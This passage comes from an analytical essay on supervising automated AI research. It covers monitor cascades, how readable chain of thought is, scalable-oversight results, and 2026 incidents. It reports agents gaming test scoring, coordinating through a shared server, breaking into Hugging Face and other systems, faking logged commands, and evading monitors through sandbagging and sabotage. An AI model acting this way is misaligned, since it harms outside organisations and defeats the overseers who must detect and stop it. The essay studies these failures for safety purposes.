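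Some of Lermen's assumptions are generous. He takes the speed of 1,000 tokens a second from NVIDIA's tests of its chips with a Meta model, and a developer's largest model might be much slower. Agents also have to wait for experiments, although Lermen expects other agents to use the chips in the meantime. But even if the agents wrote at a tenth of the speed and spent nine-tenths of their time waiting, they would still produce 100 times as much as the staff could read. And in AI 2027, OpenBrain runs 20 times as many agents as Lermen assumes.

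A more serious problem is that the amount of text is a poor measure of how much people need to read. A research director doesn't read her staff's notebooks, let alone a record of their thoughts. To follow the easy-to-hard training project from the first section, she would need to know how the agents measured difficulty, what they compared, and why the change went into the next model, which might take two pages. Lermen agrees that oversight needs compression, so his estimate is best read as measuring how much people would have to leave to whichever person or AI writes the summaries.

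People can check summaries by reading a random sample of the full transcripts. If 1% of transcripts contain a particular fault, a sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one of them. If only one transcript in a million contains it, the same sample has a 0.03% chance, and people would need to read about three million to reach 95%. Sampling is therefore a good way to find common faults, such as reporting only the best of several runs, but is unlikely to catch a single act of sabotage. It also works only if the reader recognises the fault.

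The speed of AI agents makes their research hard to check even when the volume is manageable. In AI 2027, people need several days to double-check one day of Agent-3's work. If they need three, after a month they have checked ten days of research and have 20 left to check. By the time they find a mistake, the agents may have built weeks of work on it. A developer could shorten the queue a lot by checking only the changes it is about to use in a new model. Or it could make the agents wait, which would give up some of the speed it wanted from them.

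### Alarms and habits

Another way to reduce the reading is to have cheap AI monitors look at everything and pass doubtful cases to more capable models, and finally to people. Google DeepMind's safety plans include a system like this, and Anthropic already uses one.

A monitoring system has to find very rare events. Suppose agents produce a million transcripts a day, ten of which contain serious misconduct. A monitor that catches eight of the ten and wrongly flags one in every 1,000 harmless transcripts would raise about 1,000 false alarms a day and eight real ones. A second monitor could remove most of the false alarms, but it would probably discard some of the real ones too.

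Lermen expects people to stop double-checking after the first few rounds in which everything turns out fine. Research on other kinds of automation has documented this complacency, and he thinks it will be worse in AI research because the work is hard to spot-check. False alarms also lead people to stop checking. Checking less is partly reasonable, since someone who has found nothing in 500 checks could probably spend the time better elsewhere. But those checks are evidence about one model on one kind of task, and developers replace their models every few months. Staff can easily trust a new model because the old one was reliable.

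A developer can keep reviewers attentive by planting known faults in the work they check and measuring how many they catch. Managers can track the results, but the test only covers faults that somebody has already thought of.

### Reading what the models think

A model's chain of thought is currently the most informative source for monitors. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons why it is informative. Its co-authors include Pachocki of OpenAI, Kokotajlo, and researchers from Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

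One reason is that models need to write out their reasoning to solve hard problems. A Transformer can do only a limited amount of reasoning before it has to write down an intermediate result and read it back, so a long enough chain of reasoning must pass through the text. Because models first learn from human writing, the words usually mean roughly what they would mean to a person.

The other reason is that models tend to think out loud even when they don't need to. Models have written "Let's hack" before cheating on a task. This tendency is useful but less dependable, because a model could lose it without losing any ability.

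Neither reason guarantees that the text contains the reasoning a monitor is looking for. A model might write down harmless reasoning and leave out the rest. Some dangerous acts also take little thought, such as changing one line of code to disable a safety check.

Tests confirm that models' written reasoning can omit what influenced their answers. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) describes an Anthropic experiment in which researchers gave models hints about the answers to test questions. When the models used a hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39% of the time. This is weaker evidence against monitoring than it seems, because a model may not need to write anything down to answer a simple question. Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava also found that a hint can shape the written steps even when the model doesn't mention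 it.

Lermen cites a more worrying result from Anthropic's documentation for Mythos Preview. Probes of the model's internal activity found signs that it recognised the test in about 29% of test transcripts, but the text it wrote mentioned this in only about 1%. Someone reading only the text would have greatly underestimated how often the model recognised a test.

Korbak and colleagues warned that readable reasoning might not last, partly for reasons that also appear in AI 2027, such as new designs and training that makes the reasoning look good. They add that rewarding shorter reasoning could teach a model to leave things out, and that even using a monitor to find and fix flaws in training exercises could favour models whose text doesn't alert the monitor, over many training runs. They recommend that developers measure how well they can monitor each model, publish the results, and consider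 them when deciding what to train and release. For example, if a model's reasoning became less readable during training, the developer could go back to an earlier version.

### How readability changed in 2026

For a while the measurements were reassuring. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reported that reading a model's reasoning can be far more effective than watching only its actions and outputs. In March 2026 OpenAI tested how well models could control what they wrote in their chains of thought, and concluded that their control was unlikely to be a major risk at the time.

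In September, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra stated that the model was harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers pushed it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being detected, and it could sometimes carry out certain kinds of sabotage unnoticed.

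OpenAI adds that most of this evidence comes from tests that told Astra to evade monitoring. It found no sign of messages hidden in innocent-looking text, so the risk may be mostly limited to tasks that need little reasoning. It also considers Astra better aligned than Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour. This result is less reassuring because monitoring became less reliable at the same time.

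Part of the concern was about Astra's design. Understanding AI's *OpenAI's ironic credibility problem* explains that OpenAI made a change that lets models think longer before writing each token. More of the reasoning can then happen without being written out, as with neuralese in AI 2027, though to a much smaller degree. According to Fortune (2026), Pachocki and several colleagues complained that press coverage had caused undue alarm, and said that OpenAI had limited the change. TNW (2026) noted that people on both sides of the argument had co-written the 2025 paper.

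Publishing how much unwritten reasoning a design allows would make such disputes easier to settle. Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* proposes a measure of this, based on earlier work at Google DeepMind. The measure estimates how many steps of reasoning a model can do in sequence without putting any into words. Another proposal, *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025), uses a second model to score whether a model's written reasoning is understandable and whether it includes everything needed to reach the answer.

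Pachocki (2026), in *An Alien Mind*, gives three causes for the decline in OpenAI's ability to rely on chains of thought. Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AIs. OpenAI has to train those messages, which makes it harder to avoid training the reasoning too. Models are also getting better at manipulating their own reasoning, and can solve more problems without writing anything down. He hopes OpenAI can slow or reverse the decline, partly by combining what models write with measurements of their internal activity.

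The trend seems likely to continue. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), published in November, found that better pretraining and some design changes help models reason without a chain of thought, while reinforcement learning and training on model-written data can give models more control over their chain of thought. The study measured monitorability only indirectly, but concluded that models will become harder to monitor as developers scale them up. In December, UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported that several properties that make monitoring possible were weakening in the models the institute had tested before release.

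Oversight depends on more than chains of thought. Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues interviewed 25 experts for *Loss of Oversight*, a report UK AISI published in May 2026, and identified more than 20 ways oversight could degrade. For example, agents that now keep their notes in text might store them as lists of numbers that people can't read. UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, a summary of the report, judges that existing methods largely work on today's systems, but that newer ones aren't mature enough to replace them. The experts disagreed about whether unwritten reasoning will replace written reasoning, and about whether watching and restricting what models do would be enough if it did. Developers don't routinely track many of the properties that oversight depends on, so they could lose some oversight without noticing.

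### When the checker is less capable

Someone who can read all of an agent's reasoning may still be unable to judge it. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) measured how a gap in ability affects checking by having language models play four games in which a guard tries to catch or resist an opponent. In one, the opponent hides a back door in a program that still passes its normal tests, and the guard inspects the code. In another, the guard judges a debate between two models, one of which is defending a wrong answer. The others are the party game Mafia, in which players try to identify a secret killer, and a role-play in which an AI tries to escape from a company.

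The team rated the models with Elo scores, the system used for chess players. A player rated 400 points below an opponent has a 1 / (1 + 10^(400/400)), or about 9%, chance of winning. Models with greater general ability were better judges of debates but no better at misleading the judge. In the back-door game, extra ability helped the attacker more than the guard, mainly because more capable attackers wrote more back doors that worked, though they hid them no better.

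Engels and colleagues then calculated what would happen if a trusted model checked a slightly stronger one, which checked a stronger one still. This is roughly how Aschenbrenner and OpenAI hoped to align superintelligence. For a total gap of 400 points in general ability, with the best choice of steps, the chance that every check succeeds is 51.7% for debate, 13.5% for Mafia, 10.0% for back doors and 9.4% for the escape game. The debate result is less impressive than it looks, because a judge who guesses is right half the time. Dividing the gap into more, smaller steps helps when the guard has the advantage in a game, but not when the opponent has a clear advantage.

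These results don't estimate how often supervision would fail at an AI company, because the team told the models to play the villain and calculated the chain's results without running it. In the actual back-door games, even the strongest attackers beat the weakest guards only about half the time, so a guard's success rate of 10% comes from extending the fitted lines well beyond the observed results. The more useful finding is that some kinds of checking favour the checker much more than others, so a developer can make oversight last longer by choosing how agents must present their work.

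The paper also includes a formula for how long people would keep control if every round of oversight had the same chance of failing permanently. If that chance is 5%, the chance that people are still in control falls to one half after about 13.5 rounds. With one round every four months, this takes four and a half years. If research goes ten times faster and each new model arrives ten times sooner, it takes less than six months, even if each round is as reliable as before.

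### AI that checks AI

If the volume of research is anywhere near Lermen's estimate, other models have to do most of the checking. Lermen points out that this is circular. People need a trustworthy AI to oversee the automated researchers, but building one is one of the problems they want those researchers to solve.

The checker may also share the weaknesses of the model it checks. Exame describes a simulated security test by UK AISI in which one OpenAI model, GPT-6.2 Astra, reviewed records of rule-breaking by another, GPT-6 Astra. The checker missed 19% of the violations when it saw only the actions, and 51% when it also saw the full chain of thought. OpenAI's documentation doesn't explain why the extra information made the checker worse or how many records the test included. Plausible excuses in the reasoning may have misled it. Other researchers have found cases where reading the reasoning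 exposed problems that the actions alone did not, so this one result is a poor reason to stop reading it.

Adding monitors helps only if they make different mistakes. If two monitors each miss 19% of violations, both will miss the same one about 4% of the time if their errors are independent, but 19% of the time if their errors are identical. Outside testers might therefore want to use a different company's models, but OpenAI temporarily asked UK AISI to process Astra's full reasoning only with OpenAI's own models. The institute said that this made its evaluations less effective and harder to compare.

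Using one AI model to monitor another isn't completely circular. A monitor has a narrower job than a researcher, so a developer can use an older model that it has had more time to study. People can also test the monitor on known violations and read some of the transcripts it approved. These checks give good evidence about ordinary faults, but much less about a misaligned model that behaves differently when it recognises a test.

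Lermen also thinks the checkers will fall behind because, as Aschenbrenner feared, capability research is easier to automate than alignment research. A model can't easily fake a correct answer in coding or mathematics, but it can pass an alignment test by behaving well only while it is being tested. Alignment researchers also have to decide what they are aiming for, such as how a model should behave when two people it answers to give it conflicting instructions.

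There are good reasons to think the difference is smaller than this. SWE-bench Verified, Lermen's example of a clear measure, has turned out to be flawed. Agents have also made progress on alignment where people have built a measure for bad behaviour, as in Anthropic's August experiment. Much capability research also involves open questions, on which agents have done badly.

Pachocki agrees that current methods improve easily measured skills faster, but argues that progress on alignment and monitoring has been closely tied to general progress. His examples are training on people's ratings, which was essential to early AI assistants, and chain-of-thought monitoring, which reasoning models made possible. The second example also supports Lermen's concern, because Pachocki himself says that further improvements are now making this monitoring less reliable.

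### Keeping the power to stop

A developer can still stop an agent whose work it doesn't understand if someone learns of a problem in time. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a system that monitors all internal work in which Astra models use tools. When the system finds signs of misalignment, it pages people who can stop the work. New Astra models must also pass alignment tests before staff can use them widely, and OpenAI paused work that didn't meet its new rules.

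Paging staff works less well as agents get faster. In AI 2027, Agent-4 thinks at about 50 times human speed, so if staff took two hours to respond to an alarm, each copy could do 100 hours' worth of human work before they did. A system that pauses the work until someone responds would avoid this, but every false alarm would delay research, giving managers a reason to make the system less sensitive.

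At present, a developer that finds a serious fault can pause, retrain the model or return to an earlier one. Lermen doubts that developers would still have these options with a misaligned system far more capable than people. In his scenario, such a system gives researchers false data that makes progress on capabilities look slower than it is and progress on alignment look faster. For a time, the staff can still shut down the data centre, but the data they see gives them no reason to do so.

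Stopping also depends on employees being willing to raise concerns. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, who had all worked on the 2025 paper about chains of thought. Understanding AI reports that they had been warning that OpenAI might be giving its models a new ability to conceal their thinking. OpenAI said they had mishandled sensitive information and that the decision had nothing to do with raising safety concerns, which the three dispute. Outsiders can't tell which account is right, but either way, colleagues with similar concerns may now feel less safe raising them.

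Pachocki expects developers' confidence in their monitoring to increasingly limit AI progress. This will happen only if they wait when that confidence is low, and a developer that waits could lose its lead to rivals that are a month or two behind.

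## What the incidents and pauses of 2026 show about supervision

Several times in 2026, AI agents did things their developers had not authorised, and people had to notice, find out what was happening and decide whether to stop the work. Most of the known cases come from training runs and tests, but they are the best check so far on the scenarios' claims about what a developer's staff would see and do.

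### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a test of their hacking ability broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which runs a website where developers share models and datasets. No model has ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, so some were probably impossible. Agents that got stuck on these tasks looked for ways to cheat. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but they all downloaded software from the same server, and they used that server as a message board.

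According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July, and about 700 of them joined the attack. They seem mainly to have wanted to learn how the scoring worked so they could fool it. Agents recognised in their chains of thought that the attack was outside their task, and joined anyway. Some risked their own scores by running experiments to get information for the group.

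The dates in OpenAI's technical report on the incident show how much its staff knew beforehand.

| 2026 | What the agents did | What people at OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| 12–13 May | Began leaving notes for one another during training | No recorded response |
| About 26 May | Reached the internet without permission | One team saw message-board activity and forbidden internet access |
| 26–27 June | Took control of the shared server during the hacking test | On-call staff traced an alert to the test and advised that it needn't stop |
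| 4–7 July | Overloaded the server until it failed | Responders found the intrusion, rebuilt the server and resumed testing |
| 8–13 July | Set up a new message board and broke into Hugging Face | No recorded response |
| 19–21 July | Broke into more of OpenAI's own systems | Staff followed up another alert, stopped the test, made the link to Hugging Face and announced it |

Hugging Face noticed the attack first and disclosed it on 16 July. Its staff had reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events, as Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports, but they didn't know whose agents were responsible. They had first tried to analyse the logs with commercial AI models, but the models' safeguards blocked this because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The staff instead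 used a freely available model on their own computers.

OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer concerned about its own data. On 20 July, OpenAI's investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored outside the company. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials. This was nine days after the agents first ran their own commands on Hugging Face's computers.

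Some OpenAI staff had seen signs of the message board more than six weeks before the break-in. *The Pacing of the Frontier*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, incorrectly describes the board as something OpenAI detected only after the attack. The leaders responsible for handling incidents still weren't aware of the board, or of how much it mattered, when testing resumed in July. OpenAI has since acknowledged that some signals could have triggered an earlier response.

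Part of the problem was that OpenAI already monitored chains of thought, but mainly those of the coding agents its staff used, and much less those of models in training or tests. It estimates that its present monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. This is plausible, because the agents wrote openly about what they were doing, but OpenAI built the present system knowing what had happened. An earlier warning also helps only if someone acts on it. On 27 June, two weeks before the break-in, staff had an alert and let the test continue. Under OpenAI's new rules, staff are expected to pause the work if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false.

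METR's investigators had six days at OpenAI's offices. OpenAI set the scope of their work, which excluded OpenAI's own response, and could remove non-public information from their report. Because there were more than a thousand very long transcripts, the investigators had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that they called "often-unreliable". They found that in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, an agent had made it look as if it had run a different command. OpenAI wrote that none of the tampering it observed had affected the logs its monitors see. The two claims are hard to reconcile unless they concern different records.

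### Other cases

In a case involving Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, unauthorised access occurred in June. OpenAI knew about it in August and reported it to the Australian government in September, roughly three months after it happened.

The Russian outlet The Insider reports in *OpenAI возобновила обучение самых мощных ИИ-моделей, отключив их от интернета* that agents collecting data from American government websites also went beyond their tasks and found developers' access keys on the Department of Education's site. OpenAI has been reviewing its models' activity since the Hugging Face attack and has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. This suggests that people had overlooked many incidents until they looked for them.

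OpenAI reacted much faster in September, when a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. The company dated the incident to 20 September and resumed work on 1 October, 11 days after pausing, so it must have paused almost immediately.

### What the developers stopped

By 25 July, OpenAI had stopped all training and use of the model that did most of the hacking. The decision was fairly easy because only a few employees used the model and OpenAI never intended to release it. In August, the company paused some training of its latest models for two weeks and moved resources to safety. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) traces this change to a model's escape from its test environment. OpenAI restarted its largest planned training run on 28 August.

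The September pause is more relevant to a handover because it also covered internal use of OpenAI's most capable models. A developer that has handed research to its models must be able to work without them for a while. The pause lasted only eleven days, and staff could presumably still use older models, but OpenAI did stop, and it says the pause hurt it competitively, according to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*. OpenAI also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, Reuters reported, citing the Wall Street Journal.

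During the pause, OpenAI cut its training environments off from the internet and had teams of agents try to break out. The agents succeeded in several ways and found ways to communicate between supposedly isolated tasks. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company's conclusion that agents had no trivial way to reach the internet while hiding their activity from its monitors.

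This was OpenAI's own judgement. On 22 October METR and Redwood Research published a pilot review they had done earlier in the year, which found a way for agents to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told them it had fixed every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

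Anthropic has made narrower pauses. In the summer it halted external tests of its models' hacking ability and stopped using its riskier training environments for several weeks. On 30 November it announced that it had delayed pretraining its next model from November until at least January. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, stressed that no incident had prompted the delay. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that dozens of engineers have moved from improving capabilities to working on safety and security, and that more than 100 other employees will follow.

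Smaller-scale research continues during the delay. Final training runs seem to have used only a small share of OpenAI's R&D compute in 2024. If the same is true of Anthropic, automated research could carry on largely as before.

Anthropic's new waiting period applies more directly to the handover. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, the company will not use it for research aimed at making later models more capable. Two weeks may be too short to discover the kind of behaviour OpenAI missed. OpenAI took about eight weeks after its staff first saw the message board to link its agents to the attack.

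### Calls for outside checks and a slower pace

In late July, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI developers, including Amodei, signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the American government to support an international effort to deliberately pace AI development. The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026) lists the main criticisms, among them that the signatories were naive about China and that the industry could in theory stop the work on its own. If a single company stopped, its rivals would still continue, which is the problem the signatories wanted governments to solve.

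In September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that developers must improve their models more slowly so that work on the risks can keep up. He also proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies with much the same access as employees. According to NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?*, the evaluators could investigate incidents, examine training as well as finished models, and publish their findings with limited restrictions. Anthropic committed to this arrangement, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same.

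Embedded evaluators could fix some weaknesses in METR's July investigation. An evaluator already working inside the company in May might have recognised the message board as important, and wouldn't have needed an invitation to look into it. But if the arrangement is voluntary, evaluators depend on the company to keep letting them in. One reader of the LessWrong version of METR's report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, wanted investigators to have the same access and editorial independence as the board that investigates American air accidents, and suggested making this compulsory after serious incidents.

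Amodei's second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposes principles for a federal law that would require companies to assess the risks before each new training run, before using a model internally and before selling it. Such a law would close the gap that lets OpenBrain keep its internal models from outside evaluators in AI 2027. Amodei also wants an initial legal waiting period of about 60 to 90 days before a much more capable model may help improve its successors, according to UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展*, a Chinese version of the earlier article.

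OpenAI has proposed that developers prepare a safety case, a documented argument that the risks are acceptable, before frontier training runs. On 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, also proposed limiting how far AI may surpass human intelligence. Before moving to the next level, a developer would have to prove that it had reliable safeguards, beginning with people's ability to see and understand what its models are doing. If models keep becoming harder to monitor, this requirement could stop a developer quite early. But OpenAI doesn't specify the government's role or the consequences for a company that broke the rules. Competition law is another obstacle, because an agreement between rivals to slow down could count as collusion.

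In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz accepts that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems. But he doubts that good operating practice and moderate caution will be enough for much more capable ones, and he considers even Anthropic's standards badly inadequate.

### Comparison with AI 2027

In AI 2027, the leaders hear the safety team's warnings about Agent-4 but hesitate because the evidence is circumstantial. At OpenAI, the warnings didn't reach the right leaders in time. Once staff linked the agents to a real attack on another company, nobody had to infer hidden aims, and OpenAI quickly stopped the test. The company has therefore not had to decide, as the fictional committee does, whether to give up its main research system over ambiguous evidence.

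The on-call staff's decision on 27 June is a closer parallel. They received an unusual but ambiguous alert and let the work continue. There was no committee vote, nor any sign that a rival's progress influenced them. In practice, hesitation may therefore happen earlier than in the scenario, among people who don't realise they are making an important decision.

The incidents give some reasons for optimism. People were able to stop the work every time they tried, and the agents' written reasoning helped investigators understand what had happened. OpenAI also acted faster in September than in July, even though the September incident was much less harmful. But OpenAI stopped the July test only after the damage, and another company noticed the attack first. Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, wrote in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that, in her personal view,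 the attack was a major warning shot and might be the last one.

Both arguments are sound, because they concern different parts of oversight. People kept the power to stop the work, but were slow to notice misconduct or understand how serious it was. It is still unknown whether they would use that power when they had much to lose by stopping. OpenBrain loses three months in the AI 2027 slowdown, while the pauses of 2026 lasted from 11 days to a planned minimum of six weeks. Since the AI 2027 team puts the lead among the top American developers at no more than about two months, a six-week delay could use up most of it.

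### Why tests are limited evidence about automated research

The Hugging Face agents were taking a hacking test with many of the usual safeguards switched off. OpenAI later found that the instructions and software it uses in its products could make agents more than 100 times less likely to attack systems outside their task. The impossible tasks also mattered, since they made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. An automated researcher with a sensible task and normal safeguards would probably behave better most of the time.

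METR also found that the agents were mainly trying to pass the test. Their large-scale cooperation is only weak evidence that they had lasting goals like those of Agent-4.

Some of what happened is still relevant to automated research, because researchers often get tasks that turn out to be impossible, and an automated researcher might also fake success rather than report failure. OpenAI's review found that training had sometimes rewarded models for cheating, and that cheating became more common during the runs that produced the model most responsible for the attack. Training shapes Alex in a similar way in Cotra's story.

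The known incidents are also the easier ones to notice. These agents crashed a server and broke into a company whose staff were watching for intruders. An agent that misreported an experiment's result would be harder to notice, so these cases don't show how often that happens.
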